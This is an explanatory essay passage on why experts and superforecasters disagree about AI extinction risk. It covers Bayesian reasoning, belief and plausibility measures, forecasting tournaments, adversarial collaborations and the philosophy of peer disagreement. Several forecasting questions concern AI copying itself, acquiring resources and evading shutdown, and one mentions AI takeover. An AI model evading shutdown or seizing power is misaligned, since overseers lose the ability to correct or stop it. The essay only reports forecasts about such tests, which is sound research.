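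Suppose a Bayesian gives 20% to a theory of danger and 80% to a theory of safety, then thinks of a third theory that she decides deserves 30%. She could take the 30% from both in proportion, which leaves them at 14% and 56%. But if the new theory is mainly a better version of the theory of safety, perhaps most of the 30% should come from that theory. Bayes' rule covers how to update on new evidence but not how to add a new theory, so two careful people could make this adjustment differently.

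A natural answer is that people can approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning. The blog post *some issues with bayesian epistemology* notes that this requires a procedure that people can carry out and that converges to Bayesian reasoning. Its author doesn't know what results exist on such procedures, though statisticians have studied when Bayesian reasoning itself converges to the truth.

### Hanson's "Bayesian wannabes"

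In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Robin Hanson argues that two people with a common prior can't knowingly disagree just because they have seen different things, even if neither can work out everything that the other's opinion implies. Aumann's theorem rules out such disagreement between people who have no limits on calculation. Hanson's wannabes share a prior and would like to be Bayesians, but each one's estimate is the correct Bayesian estimate plus an error. The error can be any size and can vary between situations.

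Suppose Ann and Ben are such people, and it is common knowledge that Ann puts the risk at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.12%. The set of situations in which this would be common knowledge is like the set P in Aumann's proof.

1. If both calculated perfectly, their estimates would have the same average over this set, because they share a prior.
2. Their actual estimates average 20% and 0.12%.
3. So their average errors over the set must differ by 19.88 percentage points.
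4. If Ann believes that her own errors average out to zero, she must believe that Ben's estimates are about 20 points too low on average. Ben must believe that hers are about 20 points too high.

They therefore also disagree about how biased each of them is, on average, in situations of this kind. That average is the same whichever situation they are actually in, so nothing Ann has seen privately bears on it. Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, contains an early version of the result. In it, he compares the disagreement to one between two people who always use different approximations of π. Each knows which approximation the other uses, and neither has any secret information about π.

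So even people who calculate badly can't explain a lasting disagreement by private information. Suppose an AI company's employee gives a higher estimate of the risk than an outsider who shares her prior, and he knows her estimate but openly keeps his own. She can't just say that he hasn't seen what she has seen. She has to say that he tends to underestimate in cases like this, and he has to say that she tends to overestimate.

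The result doesn't show which of them is biased. It also requires both of them to think that their own errors average out to roughly zero, and to have something close to common knowledge of the disagreement. If they don't share a prior, the first step fails and the difference may come from the priors. Hanson concludes that lasting disagreements of this kind are about priors or computation. We would need a way to find out whose calculation is better before calling a difference in computation irrational, and nobody has a way to do that for AI risk.

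### Reporting belief and plausibility instead

Perhaps we shouldn't ask people for a Bayesian probability if they can't calculate one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking separately how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The strength of the evidence for it is the "belief". One minus the strength of the evidence against it is the "plausibility", which is whatever the counter-evidence hasn't ruled out.

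His example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three we have seen, one has a star and two are blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because we know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could have stars too. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has seen. That number doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which is due entirely to ignorance of the hidden sides.

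For AI risk, Lohn divides a person's certainty into a part for catastrophe, a part against it, and a part for ignorance, which add up to one. He gets back to a probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. In a made-up example, a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% turn out to have exactly the same belief:

| | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
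| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

These two agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. That would be useful to know, and it can't be learned from their p(doom)s alone. But Lohn doubts that the real groups differ only in this way. Judging by the reasons they gave, the concerned group also saw a stronger case for catastrophe.

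The main objection is that the extra numbers don't determine what to conclude, because different rules for combining experts' opinions give different answers. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. The rule named after the statistician Arthur Dempster gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2% each. Ronald Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, because it treats the experts' conflict as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that some of these methods lead to paradoxes, and that analysts have had much less practice at giving accurate answers in this form. He replies that the aim is to communicate uncertainty better, and mentions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic, considers the approach a rich language for describing evidence.

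Turning over a hidden side of the die can raise the belief but never lower it, and can lower the plausibility but never raise it. We can therefore predict which way each will move on average, so the expected-credence test doesn't apply to them. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe also needs to know what to do with a range from 0.05% to 99.85%. But the concerned forecaster's 25% comes from comparing two small amounts of certainty that together make up 0.2% of the total, so it deserves very little trust. This is a good reason to ask the extra questions, as long as people still give a probability that others can test.

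### Motives and loyalties

People on each side often suspect the other of believing what suits it. Employees of AI companies and their investors would like AI to be safe, and people who have built a career on the danger would find it awkward if there were none. Both may also want to keep their friends' respect. Carlsmith thinks people change their minds too slowly more because of embarrassment, status and tribal loyalty than out of respect for their past estimates. He suspects his own side too, and expects that if the worry about AI turns out to have been a fantasy, he will have been foolish rather than innocently mistaken.

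Some circumstantial evidence suggests that groups influence their members' estimates. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people treat AI risk as a priority. People could be picking up high estimates from their friends, but people who are already worried could also be seeking out others who share their concern. Superforecasters may be attached to their own habit of betting against dramatic change, which helped them earn the title.

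Persistent disagreement, including between people like Ann and Carla, doesn't show that anyone is biased. The political scientist John Bullock examined the common claim that partisans would agree more as they learned if they were honest Bayesians, and found that it rests on a misunderstanding of Bayesian learning. He concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He adds that most partisans aren't Bayesians, but that their reactions to new information are surprisingly consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

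A known motive still matters to anyone who relies on a person's word. If an executive would call his product safe whether or not it was, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. The same is true of a campaigner who would call it dangerous either way. Their motives don't make their arguments any better or worse. Disregarding testimony for this reason applies equally to high and low estimates, so it gives no reason to raise or lower either unless one side's motives are stronger.

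Nobody has measured whether people who call themselves Bayesians follow the method when they estimate AI risk. There is also little direct evidence about motives in the argument, apart from some data on peer influence among people who took part in debates. Researchers could ask the same people for an estimate under their own name and again anonymously, or pay some of them for accuracy on related questions that resolve soon. If estimates from both sides moved towards the middle when people answered anonymously, loyalty would explain part of the gap. If the estimates didn't move, people would at least be reporting what they believe, though they might still believe it for bad reasons.

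## What happened when people who disagree debated each other and were scored?

If people disagree about AI risk because they lack time, incentives or good opponents, giving them all three should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a small, intensive debate in 2023. It has since scored some of the tournament's forecasts.

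### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, designed to reward accurate forecasts as well as explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

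The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they instead tested bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the others' forecasts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters held discussions for four months without either side materially moving the other. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, so their odds differ by a factor of eight. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

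The format may be partly to blame. One participant commented under the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complex topic and would have preferred calls. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If so, the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, and their 3% estimate may not represent their fields.

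Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Arguments about the goals of AI systems are no reason to expect nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably comes from a more general outlook or a habit of giving higher or lower numbers. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. That would support the superforecasters' side if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting disasters, but nobody has shown that they are.

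### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the smaller project that followed, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence should move them. The organisers chose eleven skeptics from the tournament who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers found eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart forecasters usually are.

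Both groups estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which means a population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control wouldn't count if AI systems ruled over billions of people in a rich economy.

The project lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with an opponent every two weeks. Skeptics also read a series of essays on the case for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

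| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the groups' median odds fell from 333 to 208, or from about 8.4 doublings to 7.7. By the end, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group nearly agreed, at 2% and 2.4%.

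Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had become much stronger after GPT-4's release that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

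The project also had no comparison group that spent eight weeks thinking about AI without meeting an opponent. People chosen for extreme answers often give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, which could explain some of the convergence.

### Did they understand each other's arguments?

After the tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough to absorb them. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by asking everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side.

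The skeptics argued that many things must go wrong for AI to cause extinction by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples. They also expected people to solve alignment, doubted that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and thought 2100 was too soon. The concerned group's summary of these arguments was close to the skeptics' own. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, the usefulness of power for almost any goal, and companies' incentives to be careless.

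A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's argument that *survival* requires many things to go right. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith's six steps. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making it, so it may not have been central to the debate.

Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some on both sides still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right, since a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

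### Measuring how much a question matters

The groups might also disagree because they expect different things to happen soon. If so, they should agree more when they suppose that the same events have happened. To test this, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate should be if it didn't happen, using the rule that the two later estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the present one.

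A crux is useful if its answer would change a person's estimate a lot and isn't already nearly certain. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two conditions in a measure called the value of information. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

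The values they publish match a standard measure of uncertainty,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The value of information is the average fall in H:

value = H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)]

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's uncertainty starts at 0.2173 and averages 0.2128 after she learns the answer, so the question is worth about 0.0045. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all her uncertainty, so the question is worth about 2% as much as the oracle. Logarithms give more weight to changes near zero, such as a skeptic's estimate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

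The median participant's own best question had 5.3% of the value of an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% in the skeptical group. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy will grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government will require tests of AI systems before their release, and whether AI will become a partisan issue.

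These are the medians for some of the other questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance (skeptical) | Risk if it happens (skeptical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
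| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

A solution to alignment would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the median skeptic at 0.10%. The two groups agree on how likely such a solution is. The skeptics' low estimates therefore don't depend much on alignment being solved soon. They depend more on the skeptics' expectations that killing everyone would be hard and that AI will gain power slowly.

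Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because each median comes from at most eleven people and some answers were rushed. Participants answered the question about dangerous abilities twice, with slightly different wording, first taking about ten minutes and then taking about an hour. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk if tests find those abilities was 0.25% the first time and 1% the second.

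### The best crux and why it closes so little of the gap

The question about dangerous abilities was also the best at bringing the two groups together. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was the best crux.

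Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if tests find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they do | 15% | 31.5% | |

If the tests find these abilities, Yael becomes much more worried, Blake hardly moves, and they disagree more than before. If the tests don't, Yael becomes less worried and the gap narrows. To calculate the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts for the tests into one of about 22%, using the geometric mean of their odds. They get an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than the present one. (The rounded numbers in the table give 21.7 points.)

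How much the gap should narrow depends entirely on whose forecast for the tests we use. If we use Yael's 31.5%, her later estimates average to the 22.9% she already holds, as a Bayesian's must, so she should expect no narrowing. If we use Blake's 15%, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points. The 5% therefore comes from their disagreement about what the tests will find, and the rest of the gap would remain even if they agreed about that.

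The same arithmetic explains why some questions should increase disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, puts the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, puts it at one in a billion. Riley sees a 20% chance that at least three of the five alignment researchers will halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they do and rise to about 34% if they don't. Claire puts the chance at only 1%, and her estimate of the risk wouldn't change either way. If the researchers don't halve their estimates, as Claire expects, Riley will become more worried and the two will end up further apart.

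Better cruxes may exist. The organisers didn't ask how people would react to several surprising events together, and 2030 is only a small part of the way to 2100. The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds, because a Bayesian who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think it likely that she will ever be much more worried.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about the long run. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they differed sharply on when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the skeptics gave 2450.

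So the skeptics expect AI to surpass people at most intellectual work centuries before it takes over from them. Some argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues list the reasons for this long delay as a question for further research. If the delay were much shorter, many skeptics would presumably have to raise their estimates for this century.

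Participants also estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI will cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group's odds were 1.6 times the skeptics', compared with 208 times for existential catastrophe by 2100.

This question covers a longer period than the original one and includes milder outcomes. If the skeptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. They put existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, about a nineteenth of that. Milder outcomes, or an unusually safe first century, would have to account for the rest of the difference. The skeptics did spread their probability more evenly than the concerned group, though not necessarily this evenly.

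Another question, which helps separate the severity of the outcome from its timing, asked how likely AI is to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave 32%, and the median skeptic gave 1%, about eight times the skeptics' estimate for existential catastrophe. The groups' odds still differ by a factor of 47, so most of their disagreement about this century would remain even if both sides ignored the question of whether anyone survives.

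Neither group trusts its distant forecasts very much. One concerned participant called hers a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a skeptic said such long-term forecasts are very unreliable. The 40% and 30% forecasts may be close partly because nobody has much basis for a confident answer over a thousand years.

### Different views of how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues think that part of the disagreement isn't about AI. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. These are two of the reference classes that give people very different starting probabilities. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the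 future.

In the discussion of the institute's summary, one reader questioned whether this is a general difference in outlook. People in the concerned group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, and so could be making an exception for an idea they like. Another reader suggested that the debate itself puts the two sides in these roles, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come. This could make concerned people look fonder of theory than they are. The first reader replied that even so, their theories are no more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

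Tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, which is some evidence for a general outlook. Researchers would have to watch the same people debate another topic to find out whether their trust in theory is also general. Rosenberg and colleagues propose this, and also wonder whether personality plays a part. They noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which could mean skeptics are more conscientious, but neither group took a personality test.

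Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information than to follow their peers to fit in.

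The trust between the two groups isn't quite equal. The median concerned participant would be at 28% if superforecasters became much more worried and at 17% if they didn't, whereas the median skeptic would stay at 0.10% whether or not the alignment researchers became less worried. The skeptics gave the researchers only a 3% chance of becoming less worried by 2030, so it would surprise them if it happened. A skeptic could say that the researchers would only be moving towards what she already believes, but a Bayesian would ignore the change only if she thought it was equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous.

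### How often do opponents change their minds elsewhere?

Opponents in other fields don't usually persuade each other either, so the small movement in 2023 is weaker evidence of anything particular to AI risk. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics, and asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results had supported their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

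In the AI project, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error. A move from 21% to 18% counts as a change in a forecasting project, while a scholar who became slightly less confident in her theory might have answered "no" or "it's complicated", so the results don't show that the AI participants were twice as open-minded as the scholars. Most of the changes in the AI project also had little to do with the other side.

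The 34% may be too high for adversarial collaborations in general. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that was complete or nearly so, which leaves out opponents who quarrelled and gave up. The scholars also reported on themselves and each other from memory, whereas participants in the AI debate recorded numbers before and after.

Unlike people who argue about AI, these scholars could design an experiment together and see how it came out. Even then, they often found that each theory held under different conditions. So eight weeks of debate without a decisive experiment would probably not close a 208-fold gap in odds on almost any subject, and the failure to converge is only weak evidence that people are especially stubborn about AI.

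### What the first scores show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

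Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

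Each result was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the skeptics'. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of them, so the fair ratio is likely much lower. Either way, the results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, so they bear on the skeptics' expectation that AI will take centuries to displace humans, but much less on whether AI will be dangerous when it does.

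The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that technology advances quickly, though different experts specialised in each field.

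Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This partly supports the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, at least for the questions that have resolved so far. Many of those questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. AI was an exception to this pattern, and people who argue about AI risk disagree about how far it will depart from the pattern in the future.

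The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the scores gave no reason to favor either high or low estimates of existential risk. This is a weak test, because the participants had similar scores and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. One commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that some forecasting groups with outstanding records, such as Samotsvety and Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this was a very small sample from a community in which such views are common.

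Even a strong correlation would leave much uncertain about forecasts for 2100, because most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years ahead, and nobody knows how much of that skill remains over 75 years. More tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the cruxes from 2023 will also resolve by the end of 2030. These results will show which group was better at predicting AI over several years, but not how much to trust its estimate for 2100.

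### Did another year of AI progress narrow the differences?

More recently, experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel answered the same question twice, nine months apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans ranks at level 10.

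Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade as the most likely outcome in the first survey, but a technology of the century by 2026.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do, at least on some measures. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The median superforecaster also expects that by 2028 AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expects this by 2030.

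We would expect this from two groups of reasonable people who watch the same evidence about AI's abilities, but their estimates of existential risk may not have moved closer too. The published highlights of Wave 8 include no question about extinction, and a person can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be more dangerous. Of the superforecasters, 69.8% predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

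LEAP's experts are also a different group from the concerned participants of 2023. They come from science, industry, economics and policy, and most were not chosen for being worried about AI. The gap between them and the superforecasters could narrow while the gap between the superforecasters and people who put the risk at 20% or more stayed the same. Asking the 22 participants from 2023 the same question again would be a more direct test, because they wrote down three years ago how much various developments in AI should change their minds.

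## Why does learning of the disagreement not end it?

The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration understood each other's main arguments and still ended with very different estimates, even though an opponent's estimate is evidence too. Philosophers dispute whether it is reasonable to keep one's estimate after learning that others disagree.

### Should a peer's opinion count as much as your own?

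Philosophers who study disagreement usually consider epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at assessing it. Conciliatory philosophers think that learning of a peer's disagreement should move you towards the peer's view, often halfway. Steadfast philosophers think that you may sometimes stay close to your own view, because your original evidence can still justify it.

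Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the conciliatory position with an example. Two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, so she would conclude that she is the better judge merely by comparing her verdicts with his. Elga considers this absurd and infers that she should have been 50% confident each time.

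Elga argues that giving equal weight to the views of our peers would not force us to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial, because we seldom count our opponents on controversial questions as peers. Two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so each thinks the other is wrong about many closely related matters. Similarly, a forecaster who is concerned about AI thinks the skeptic is wrong about how hard alignment is and how quickly AI will gain power. Even if she sets aside her own estimate of the risk, she has grounds to think he is less likely to be right, and he has the same kind of grounds for thinking this about her.

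This reply saves the theory but makes it nearly useless here, since each side's peers are mostly people who already agree with it. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, argues that you must assess an opponent independently of your own initial reasoning on the disputed matter. It is hard to decide how much to set aside. If the concerned forecaster sets aside everything she believes about AI, she can judge the skeptic only by things like his training, hours of study and forecasting record, and she has little reason to rank him below herself. That seems fairer than setting aside only her final estimate, because the two groups disagree mostly about the related questions. But it may also discard knowledge she needs to judge him, just as someone who forgot everything she knew about medicine couldn't tell a good doctor from a quack.

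Finding the other side's number absurd doesn't settle the disagreement. In an example of Christensen's that Elga discusses, two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 each while the other calculates $280. The first friend can reasonably dismiss the second answer. Elga adds that this changes if the second friend finds $28 just as absurd and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind. Many skeptics find 20% absurd and many concerned people find 0.12% absurd, but there are no settled past disputes about AI catastrophe from which to judge whose sense of absurdity is more reliable.

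### Can the original evidence still justify your view?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving equal weight to both opinions ignores the evidence behind them. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One gives 20%, and the other badly overestimates the strength of the evidence and gives 80%. If they split the difference, both go to 50%, and the person who was right moves as far as the person who was wrong. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one person gives 70% and the other 90%. Splitting the difference takes both to 80%, which the equal-weight view counts as reasonable. Kelly doubts that two people who both misjudged the evidence can make their belief rational just by averaging their credences.

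His alternative is that a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it. Although this view is called "steadfast", it still allows disagreement to lower a person's confidence. A mathematician who has proved a conjecture should become less certain if one colleague after another independently rejects the proof, even if the proof is sound. But the proof is still evidence for the conjecture. In the case where the two credences are 20% and 80%, both people should probably end up between 20% and 50%.

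The two people can't easily tell which of them read the evidence correctly. Elga points out that even if you have judged a series of claims much better than your friend, comparing verdicts gives you no sign of it. Kelly thinks people usually have some ability, though an imperfect one, to tell whether they have reasoned well. That is plausible for a proof, which can be checked line by line, but less so for a judgement about whether training will produce dangerous goals. Both the skeptics and the concerned group could read Kelly and decide that they are the ones who may keep their view.

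Kelly also argues that the equal-weight view depends on the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that only one credence is reasonable on a given body of evidence. Suppose instead that 70% and a slightly lower credence are both reasonable on the same evidence. Two people who hold these credences, and who always knew that both were reasonable, learn nothing troubling when they discover that they disagree. Anyone who believes that rational people can start from different priors could use this defence. But Kelly's example involves a small difference, and extending the defence to a 208-fold gap in odds requires a very permissive view of rationality.

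### Do people meet their own standards?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, and set aside the question of which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest, even if nobody is lying, when it exists mainly because the people in it systematically break those standards.

Cowen and Hanson note that 94% of university professors in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and that almost half of the sociologists in another expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticise such self-favouring beliefs in others. If everyone still starts out believing that they reason better than most people, chance influences, such as their mood when they first heard about a topic, can produce endless disagreements. People who learn about Aumann's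 theorem continue to disagree, so ignorance of it doesn't seem to be the reason. Academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralysing self-doubt.

One objection to self-favouring priors is that a person's chance of being right may depend on his experience, intelligence or education, but not on his being the one who holds the prior. A skeptic who trusts superforecasters because of their records has given a reason that anyone can check, but he gives no such reason if he trusts his own judgement only because it is his.

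Cowen and Hanson call their conclusion tentative, and they base it on general observations about people rather than on a study of any particular dispute. It doesn't show that either side of the argument about AI is dishonest. It suggests a useful test of a person's reason for not deferring, which is whether she would accept the same reason from her opponent.

### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

The same dispute divides people who use Bayesian language. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that in nearly all cases your own conviction should count no more than that of one other peer. In his example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver, who knows only these numbers and that the two are peers, should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam then moves back up because of the leaf shapes, he counts the leaves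 twice, since they already contributed to his 80%.

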